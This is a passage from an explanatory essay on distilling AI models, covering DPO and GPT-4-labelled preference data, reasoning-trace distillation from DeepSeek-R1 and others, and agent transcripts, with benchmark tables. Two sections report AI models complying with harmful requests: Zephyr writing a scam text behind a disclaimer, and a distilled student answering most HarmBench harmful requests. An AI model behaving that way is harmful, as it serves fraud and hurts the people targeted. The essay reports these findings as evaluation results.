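
$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward can thus be read off from how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did. Put this expression into the loss that OpenAI used for its reward model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss becomes

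$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss doesn't use a separate reward model. It uses the assistant's own probabilities instead. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1, as for Zephyr. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes each token of the preferred answer about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely, the logarithms become roughly +10 and −10, the bracket becomes 2, and the loss falls to 0.13.

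DPO also takes little compute, because the model doesn't generate any text during training and only computes the probabilities of text that already exists. Tunstall and colleagues' runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, later compared DPO with PPO, OpenAI's algorithm. DPO took about four hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower, though the team did little to tune PPO.

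Nobody wrote or ranked an answer for Zephyr. People had written some of the prompts, but the Hugging Face team hired no annotators. The results looked like those of a much larger and more expensive assistant:

| Model | Parameters | Preference labels | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 90.6% | 61.4 |
| Vicuna | 33 billion | none | 7.12 | 89.0% | 59.2 |
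| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | human | 6.86 | 92.7% | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | human | 7.94 | 89.4% | – |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | human | 8.99 | 95.3% | – |

MT-Bench is GPT-4's average rating, out of 10, of a model's answers in two-turn conversations. AlpacaEval is the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003. GPT-4 therefore supplied both Zephyr's training labels and its scores, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models that learned from it. Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, was also strong for its size, matching a 34-billion-parameter LLaMA on many tests, so Zephyr's win over Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench is weak evidence of how machine labels compare with human ones. Llama 2 Chat, the larger model, stayed well ahead on knowledge, and Zephyr was far behind the commercial assistants in maths and coding.

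The researchers also trained four versions to see which stage mattered. The model trained with DPO alone, without supervised fine-tuning first, scored 4.76 on MT-Bench and won 31% of AlpacaEval comparisons. It had not learned the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate turns after it had answered. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 6.64 and 86%. Adding one pass of DPO raised the MT-Bench score to 7.00 but left the AlpacaEval result at 86% (the 0.4-point difference was well within the error). Training the fine-tuned model further to copy UltraFeedback's best answers lowered the scores to 6.19 and 79%. DPO on the same data did better, which suggests that the rejected answers helped.

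Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted UltraFeedback by score and found answers that had scathing critiques but an overall mark of 10. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Argilla reports that Zephyr's data had used the overall marks, although Tunstall and colleagues describe using the average of the aspect scores. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the averages, the preferred answer changed in about half of them. It then trained a new model, Notus, on the new pairs with Zephyr's recipe. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and 91.4% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as Zephyr, perhaps because either set of marks could still tell the strong models in the pool from the weak ones.

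### How close the labels come to human ones

Zephyr showed that machine labels could produce a popular assistant, but nobody trained the same model on human labels to find out what a developer gives up by using machine ones. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) at Stanford had made such a comparison five months earlier in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, and collected labels for the pairs from both crowd workers and OpenAI's models.

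Crowd workers cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons, while a pool of 13 simulated judges cost $12. The simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt.

Those prices give a rough idea of what UltraFeedback saved. Its 340,025 comparisons would cost $102,000 at the crowd workers' rate, against about $4,100 for simulated judges. The actual cost was presumably higher than $4,100, since GPT-4 wrote reasons and critiques as well as choices. Dubois and colleagues expected a person to take about a minute per comparison, so a small team would have had to recruit, for example, forty contractors for some 18 working days.

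In the Stanford group's experiment, GPT-4's labels improved the model less than human labels did, despite agreement in the mid-sixties. The group ran PPO once with human labels and once with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, then had people compare the results with text-davinci-003. The model won 44% of comparisons before PPO, 50% after training on GPT-4's labels and 55% after training on human ones, so GPT-4's labels produced about half the gain. Each figure has an error of nearly two points, and the people who judged the models came from the same small group that had labelled the training pairs, which favours the human-labelled model. The gap is probably real, but I would not put much weight on its size.

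The kind of mistake each judge makes may explain this. People often disagree with each other, while GPT-4 gives nearly the same verdict every time. Lambert, who also worked on Zephyr, writes in a Manning textbook that, as a rule of thumb, human data has high noise and low bias, while machine preference data has low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out when many judgments are combined. If each of 25 independent judges is right 65% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But asking one judge 25 times doesn't help if it makes the same error on the same kind of answer each time, and a student trained on its labels learns that error.

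Cui and colleagues' own checks are consistent with this. They had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so guessing would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 matched an individual student in 59.7% of cases, about as often as the students matched each other, and it matched their majority in 68.6%. GPT-4 and people differed more on some types of prompt than on average. On one test set, people gave the researchers' model a win rate of 46% and GPT-4 gave it 61%. On another, people gave it 68% and GPT-4 gave it 57%. GPT-4 was also too harsh on the model's reasoning. When an expert worked out the correct answers to the maths, coding and logic questions, the results closely matched the students' verdicts.

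Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it predicted human choices correctly 66.8% of the time across four human-labelled datasets. Adding 409,677 human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%. But those comparisons came from three of the four test datasets, and on the fourth, accuracy was almost the same without them (65.1%) as with them (65.2%). The human data may have helped mainly by fitting the model to the habits of particular groups of labellers.

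By late 2024, it mattered little which strong model was the judge. The *Tulu 3* team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained a student on each set of labels. The students' average scores ranged from 56.6 with the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The student trained on Llama 3.1 405B's labels scored 57.2. A follower could get almost the same result from a judge it ran itself, without a frontier company's permission. The team also took prompts from existing datasets, including two with human labels, and regenerated the answers and labels with its own pipeline. The regenerated versions trained better students than the originals, but because the answers changed along with the labels, the improvement can't be credited to the judge.

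More recent comparisons have found that the machine judge is good, but differ on whether it is good enough to use alone. In *TaP* (2025), people and models compared answers to 300 prompts. People agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and models agreed with people around 80% of the time, or 90% in one case. Models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. They may share tastes that people do not, or they may only be more consistent.

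*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) separates questions with a clear better answer from matters of taste, and compares ways of labelling with a trusted set of human labels:

| Who labels the pair | Clear cases | Matters of taste |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| A model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar examples retrieved for the model | 93% | 84% |

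The model alone came last in both columns, and it did worst on taste. People and models together did better than either alone. I think this is the most useful of the recent comparisons, because it suggests that a developer can use a small amount of human effort to guide the judge instead of having people label everything. Its weakness is that it scored the methods against human labels, which may favour methods that involve people.

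The latest evidence comes from a small study, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), in which four people recruited on a campus judged 250 pairs of answers from small open models. In all six comparisons between training methods, they favored the same method as a machine judge. This supports using a model to decide which of two assistants is better. It is weaker evidence for training on a model's labels, because the labels tested in the study came from another source.

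### What students inherit from the judge

The best-documented bias in model judges is a preference for longer answers, and people share it. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated judges 64%. People preferred answers with lists 69% of the time and simulated judges 63%. Training increased the student's average answer from 278 characters to 683 with human labels and to 638 with simulated ones. Some of the extra text was false. When asked who made Berlin, the model trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans had conquered the city and named it "Berlinium".

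DPO can make this worse. An answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, so the same small change per token counts for twice as much in an answer twice as long. *Tulu 3* divided each logarithm in the loss by the length of its answer. In tests on UltraFeedback with an early version of the model, this was the only variant that improved on the supervised model's average score of 55.7. Its best setting reached 57.3, while ordinary DPO reached 55.2.

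Other biases come from how a developer prompts the judge. Simulated judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that mixing pairs with contradictory preferences taught reward models to rely on surface features such as formatting. Fixes such as shuffling remove only the biases that someone has noticed. Checking is also increasingly automated. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared open preference datasets by having one model score the preferred and rejected answers and another judge their difficulty and quality, so a bias shared by those two models and the one that labelled the data would go unnoticed.

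Preference labels can also favor one value over another without anyone having decided which matters more. None of UltraFeedback's four scores measures safety, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add conversations about it. The scores are averaged to choose the preferred answer, so when helpfulness conflicts with safety, the choice depends on that average. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, examines this conflict in the pairs used to train Zephyr and Tülu 3. Models trained on such pairs may comply with harmful requests. When asked to write a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

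### Where developers still pay people

Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind the leading companies' latest models comes from humans and how much from machines, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). Companies still use hired annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats labels from people employed by the developer or a data company as the standard arrangement, and proposes ordinary users as a cheaper source. Because users click carelessly, the researchers show them answers from two different models, use each person's record of choices to estimate who is paying attention, and discard the other users' labels.

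The evidence above suggests that money for human judgment is best spent on matters of taste, specialist subjects where the model judge makes mistakes, a small trusted set for checking the model's labels, and the final test. Even the final test is costly for a small group. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 each time people evaluated one model on 805 prompts.

### Little gain in ability

Preference training improved the student's chat answers more than its abilities. Cui and colleagues trained their own 13-billion-parameter assistant with PPO, using the reward model trained on both UltraFeedback and the larger set of human comparisons. The assistant's average win rate on three chat benchmarks rose by 16.8 points. Its average on eleven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading rose only from 63.3 to 64.3, and the assistant still trailed GPT-3.5 in maths and coding.

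Making the preference data more specialised did not help much either. *Tulu 3* tested extra preference sets for maths, coding and following precise instructions. The instruction set improved its target skill, but the maths and coding sets did not, and they slightly lowered the average score. Adding new prompts helped more than adding pairs for existing ones, and expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without new prompts made no real difference. Including the student's own answers in the comparisons also helped, as the OpenAssistant results had suggested. The best mix, which had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on that model and by 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the larger student had less to learn from UltraFeedback because weaker models had written most of the answers in it.

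A preference label gives the student very little information about how to solve a problem. It only marks one worked answer as better than another, even when both are wrong. For maths, *Tulu 3* used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

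## 2025: reasoning traces, and students that gained real ability

In 2025, reasoning traces became the main thing that followers copied. Unlike a preference label, a trace contains all the steps towards an answer, including the wrong ones. OpenAI had released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before they answer. OpenAI hid o1's working, but within a few months Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese company DeepSeek all offered models whose working users could read and save.

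### From a problem to a training example

Making the data takes four steps:

1. The developer gathers problems, mostly ones whose answers a program can check, such as competition maths or programming puzzles.
2. The teacher writes out its working and a final answer for each problem, often several times over.
3. A script discards the attempts that fail the check. In maths it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
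4. The developer fine-tunes the student to predict everything the teacher wrote, given only the problem.

Suppose the problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or 5. The teacher counts 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5 and adds them to get 52. It then notes that 15, 30 and four other numbers are in both lists, and subtracts 6 to get 46. The script checks only the final answer, 46. The student trains on every token, including the mistake and its correction, with the same loss that Alpaca's developers used on finished answers.

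DeepSeek gave the fullest early account of the method. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, together with six smaller students. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*, the team first ran reinforcement learning on the company's 671-billion-parameter base model without any human-written solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer. Training then made an attempt more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

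$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, ignoring a second reward for correct formatting. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. AIME is a 30-question competition for strong American high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right. The attempts also grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

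This reasoning often mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. Annotators rewrote some of it in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team used these examples to train a model whose reasoning was easier to read, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They sampled that model many times on a wide range of problems and kept the correct attempts.

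The resulting set has 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in maths, 211,129 in code and 177,812 general requests such as writing tasks. They average 5,355 tokens, about 140 times the length of the answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $10,000, or a little over a cent per example. The team used the set for a supervised stage of R1's own training, then trained R1 further with reinforcement learning. The six students received only the supervised stage.

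### What DeepSeek's students could do

Each student started as an open-weight model, either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, and trained on the 800,000 examples two or three times. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench has competitive programming tasks.

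| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student from Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student from Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Llama | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
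| Student from Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student differ less in the compute they need to run than in total size.

How much of this came from the traces depends on where the students started. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary assistant version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 26.7 on AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA. Measured from those scores, DeepSeek's student closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA. In 2023, conversation data had closed about a fifth of the gap to ChatGPT in knowledge and school maths. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek started from the base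 model rather than the assistant, but that can't explain such a large difference.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a follower could do without the teacher by running reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps and included over five million attempts at questions. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6, 62.1 and 57.2. On MATH-500, where both were near the maximum score, they scored 91.6 and 94.3.

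A follower with access to a teacher model got a better model from far fewer examples. Only the second developer gets this benefit, because the distilled student relied on reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done on a much larger model. Guo and colleagues conclude that going past the best existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They expected that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would help substantially, but they did not try it.

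Small models had particular trouble learning without a teacher. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model improved from 7.9% to 22.3%, but the distilled 7-billion-parameter student reached 55.5%.

### How few traces a large student needs

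DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples without finding out how many it needed. Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tried to use as few as possible. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that a 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve. From the 24,496 that remained, they picked subjects at random and drew questions from them, favoring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples across 50 subjects.

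Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, compared with 60.0 for Gemini, the teacher. Its MATH-500 score rose from 84.0 to 92.6 and its GPQA score from 49.0 to 56.6.

The choice of examples mattered. A model trained on a thousand examples drawn at random scored only 36.7% on AIME, while one trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%. Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, and the resulting model answered one more of AIME's 30 questions correctly than the model trained on the chosen thousand.

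The team raised the AIME score further, to 56.7, without more training. When the model tried to stop reasoning, the software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". The model then kept reasoning and often found a mistake. In one example, it had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the software added "Wait", it reread the question and counted three. The gains leveled off after about six of these extensions.

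Muennighoff and colleagues included wrong answers in the training set because they wanted to convey the process of reasoning. A grader model judged 53.6% of the thousand answers correct.

*Sky-T1*, from the NovaSky team at Berkeley, followed the four-step recipe more closely in the same month. The team took 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, and discarded the incorrect ones. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the rest in a tidier format. Fine-tuning the same Qwen assistant took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450, excluding the teacher's computing. Its AIME score rose from 16.7 to 43.3, compared with the teacher's 50.0, and its GPQA score rose from 45.5 to 56.8, above the teacher's 52.5.

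The two groups started from the same model but reported AIME scores for it that differ by ten points, or three questions, so small differences on this test mean little. For example, NovaSky reports that adding programming examples to a maths-only training set lowered the AIME score from 43.3 to 36.7, a drop of two questions that lasted until the team added harder problems.

### OpenThoughts and the choice of data

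Neither project showed which features generally make a dataset good. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out. For each one, they changed one step in making the data, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, code and science. The questions differed between experiments, so the scores below can be compared only within a row.

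| Choice | Better option | Score | Worse option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of programming questions | Best of 27 sources | 38.8 | Weakest source | 21.6 |
| Mixing programming sources | Best two | 41.3 | Best sixteen | 36.4 |
| Filtering maths answers | Random half | 41.6 | Those a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 |
| Teacher for maths | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |

The source of the questions had the largest effect, but it mattered little whether people or machines had written them. On the maths tests, students trained on the best machine-written questions scored 58.8, and those trained on the best human-written ones scored 58.5. Choosing hard questions also helped, whether the team asked a model to rate difficulty or picked questions that drew long answers. Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as using 16 times as many questions, so a developer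 short of good problems can reuse the ones it has.

Checking the answers brought no gain, although DeepSeek and NovaSky had both done it. The result may depend on the student. On an earlier version of the dataset, discarding wrong answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. One likely drawback of checking is that it removes more of the hard questions, which make the best training data. R1 solved over 75% of the questions that a model had rated easiest but less than 57% of the hardest.

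Filtering the teacher's traces can still help on a narrow task where the teacher is unreliable. Guha and colleagues had R1 label 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, and kept only the traces whose label matched the majority. Training on these traces raised a 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 27.1% to 81.9%, above R1's 73.9%.

The final dataset combined the best choice at each step and contained 1.2 million examples. The student, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, up from 24.0, while its teacher averaged 64.2. DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.9. Two other groups had trained DeepSeek's student further with reinforcement learning, and their models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9 and 51.6. OpenThinker3-7B scored slightly higher than both with better traces and no reinforcement learning.

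One headline gain looks overstated. Guha and colleagues report in *OpenThoughts* that OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's student by 20.5 points on GPQA, based on a score of 33.2 for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had measured that model at 49.1, and an appendix to *OpenThoughts* gives an average of 48.8 over 43 runs, so the true gain was probably closer to five points.

### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

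QwQ-32B was the better teacher in these experiments, even though R1 outscored it by 8 points on GPQA, 9 on a programming test and 23 on an engineering entrance exam. The team had also chosen its questions and filters with R1 as the teacher, which should have favoured R1. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did much worse, partly because it left out the marks that the testing software uses to find code. As a result, its own programs and its student's scored close to zero.

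Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also a disappointing teacher. Guha and colleagues replaced the reasoning traces for Muennighoff's thousand questions, and the model trained on Claude's traces scored 40.0 on AIME and 51.5 on GPQA, compared with 56.7 and 63.6 for the model trained on R1's.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found the same thing across many pairs of models. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter student, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher was a poor match for a 14-billion-parameter student. Traces from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, often gave worse results, possibly because their style was unfamiliar to students from other families. Neither size nor family reliably predicted the best pairing.

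The clearest causal test comes from *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), in which a student learns from both its own attempts and a teacher's token-by-token preferences. The researchers compared two 8-billion-parameter teachers with almost identical accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%. They had trained the second to be brief. The student reached 58.96% with the first teacher and 56.88% with the second.

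Short reasoning traces could be hard to copy because a strong teacher can skip steps that its student may need. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 10 large steps, and a weaker student gets each such step right 80% of the time. The student completes the solution with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. If the teacher spells out the same solution in 40 small steps and the student gets each right 99% of the time, the probability is $0.99^{40}$, or 67%.

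Whether a stronger teacher is the better choice can depend on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral got better results training small base models with Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher than with the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In the later assistant stage, the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1 helped more. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which also concerns base training, found that a weaker teacher could improve a stronger student, and that making the teacher larger or training it longer could make the student worse.

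Followers may not need to learn from the best frontier model. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two leading open projects, have struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Such a model may also be open-weight, in which case followers can run it themselves.

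### Why copying worked this time

Much of the gain seems to have come from the traces including the steps as well as the result. In another experiment, Guha and colleagues took 12,000 traces averaging 11,593 tokens and cut the passages where the teacher reconsidered its work, which they located by phrases such as "but wait". The average length fell to 328 tokens, and the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. This cut removed both length and self-correction, so it can't show which mattered more. When the team kept the passages but dropped every trace longer than 2,048 tokens, the student's average score was 34.2, though that also left fewer examples.

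A student that writes out long working also uses more computation on each question, but extra computation alone doesn't produce the gain. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model writing one long trace can correct its earlier lines.

Automatic checking mattered most in training the teacher, before anyone made the students' training data. DeepSeek used a program to reward correct answers, so no person had to read the working. Automatic checking also changed how developers judged their students. A student could win high ratings in 2023 with a confident manner, but AIME answers are either right or wrong, so developers would have seen at once if their student had copied only the teacher's style.

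The base models had changed too. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about fifteen times as many as LLaMA was trained on, including a large amount of maths and code. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a modern base model's pretraining already includes so much reasoning that a thousand examples mainly activate an ability it has. This applies Zhou and colleagues' argument from *LIMA* to maths, where it has better support because the tests have right answers.

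Guo and colleagues say that they did not deliberately use synthetic data, but that some web pages in their base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. To rule out earlier exposure to reasoning traces, they also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, which predated o1. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 7.9% to 22.3%, so some of its ability did not depend on copied traces.

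The base model still mattered when the traces were the same. After training on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 37.0 on AIME 2024 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 54.3. None of these projects trained a 2023 base model on 2025 traces, so their results don't show exactly how much of the gain came from the traces and how much from the base models.

### What the traces replaced

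Without a teacher model, a follower would have to pay people who can solve competition problems to write out their working. Suppose each solution takes an hour and costs $75, the rate assumed above for a researcher's time. The roughly 600,000 reasoning examples in DeepSeek's set would then cost $45 million and take forty experts seven and a half years to write. Muennighoff's thousand would cost $75,000 and take them about three days. The $45 million figure exaggerates the saving, since no follower would commission so many solutions. If a thousand good examples were enough, a teacher model saved little time.

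Human solutions also differ from reasoning traces in content, not only in cost. Guo and colleagues argue that human solutions are often poor training material because they leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to see. A textbook proof, for example, gives only the finished argument. Someone paid to write down every doubt and wrong turn would produce something closer to a trace, but more slowly.

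People still supplied much of the rest, including many of the competition problems and the reference answers. DeepSeek built its programming tests using correct and incorrect solutions that people had submitted to contest websites. Its annotators also checked the reasoning on general requests. Lambert writes that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of making such a dataset.

### What students still lacked

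Smaller students gained less and needed far more data to gain anything. The models in the next table all started from Qwen2.5 assistants. Guha and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter students started with an average score of 15.0 on AIME 2024.

| Student | Parameters | Training examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 32 billion | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
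| Sky-T1 | 32 billion | 17,000 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 7 billion | 17,000 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| OpenThinker | 7 billion | 114,000 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| OpenThinker2 | 7 billion | 1 million | 15.0 | 60.7 |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 1.2 million | 15.0 | 69.0 |

Bespoke-Stratos used questions from the same sources as Sky-T1, with R1 as the teacher, and its 7-billion-parameter student showed no measurable gain on this test. NovaSky's students below 32 billion parameters also struggled. They kept generating repetitive text, and one with 14 billion parameters improved only from 42.6% to 46.3% on a programming test. The later gains did not come from more data alone, because the OpenThoughts team also improved its questions and changed its teacher. Still, a small student evidently needs training in much of what a larger one can already do.

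As students got smaller, they lost factual knowledge faster than problem-solving skill. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 47% of its score on GPQA, where random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. The student beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on AIME but lost to it by 16 points on GPQA. As with the 2023 imitations, a procedure recurs across thousands of examples while a single fact may appear only once, and a small model can store fewer such facts.

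*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, uses DeepSeek's table to estimate the computing power that distillation saves. The author warns against reading too much into a few benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which the essay treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. The author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had equally broad abilities.

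OpenThinker3-7B also made no progress on a set of expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 12.7% before training and 10.2% after. This is weak evidence about how much a student can gain by copying, because the teacher scored only 10.3%.

The new ability was also brittle. Guha and colleagues gave models several versions of a simple reasoning puzzle that differed only in details such as the numbers. The 32-billion-parameter OpenThinker was nearly always right on two versions and nearly always wrong on another, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. Distillation may not be the cause, since QwQ-32B, whose developers had used reinforcement learning, varied about as much as the distilled models.

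Training on traces also weakened the students' refusals. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant gave a fully harmful answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. The training data did not cover safety. A follower that copies a teacher's maths therefore has to add safety training, or lose some of the safety behaviour that the student's original developer trained into it.

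Traces alone are also not enough to make a model competitive. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks. Lambert describes copied traces as the start of a long process, useful mainly when a developer moves into a new subject. The developer then generates and filters more data, and trains the model at length on its own attempts. That later training has contributed a growing share of final performance since 2025.

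## 2025 and 2026: agent transcripts at scale and the dispute over Chinese developers

By late 2025 the most useful new models were agents, which could search a company's files, run programs, read the results and continue until they had finished a task. A follower that wanted its own agent could copy a stronger model's transcripts, which are full records of the model at work. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of collecting millions of outputs of this kind. The accusers gave numbers but have published little of the evidence behind them.

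### What a transcript contains

Suppose a user reports that an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches the code for the payment function, opens two files and writes a small test, which fails. It guesses that a retry after a slow connection repeats the charge, so it changes one line. The test still fails because another file has the same fault, so the agent fixes that file too, and the test passes. The transcript contains every command, everything the computer returned and, if the teacher reveals it, the reasoning between steps.

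A developer fine-tunes a student on transcripts much as it would on reasoning traces, except that the teacher wrote only part of the text. Developers usually train the student to predict that part alone:

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 if the teacher wrote that token and 0 if the computer returned it. The student reads the error messages but isn't trained to predict them.

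People rarely produce such records. A programmer who fixes the double charge leaves two changed lines and a short note, but no record of the search or the failed test. An AI developer who wants those steps has to pay someone to record and explain them. If the job takes two hours at the $75 an hour assumed earlier, each transcript costs $150.

Producing a transcript with a model is much cheaper than having a person write it. Suppose the task takes 30 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the model. The finished transcript has 30,000 tokens, but the model processes about 465,000 because it rereads everything so far at every step. At the 2025 list prices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the transcript costs about $1.60.

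### Why transcripts aren't enough

A student model trained on transcripts learns only from situations its teacher encountered. If the student deletes the wrong file, which the teacher never did, it has no example of how to recover. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts covers those cases. Lambert points out in Interconnects that the attempts have to come from the model in training, and that generating them takes most of the computing.

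In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect describe transcripts that include the reasoning as ideal for getting an agent started in a new area. They think a million transcripts from Claude or GPT would have taken a developer much closer to the frontier in earlier years than they would now, because reinforcement learning now makes up more of the training.

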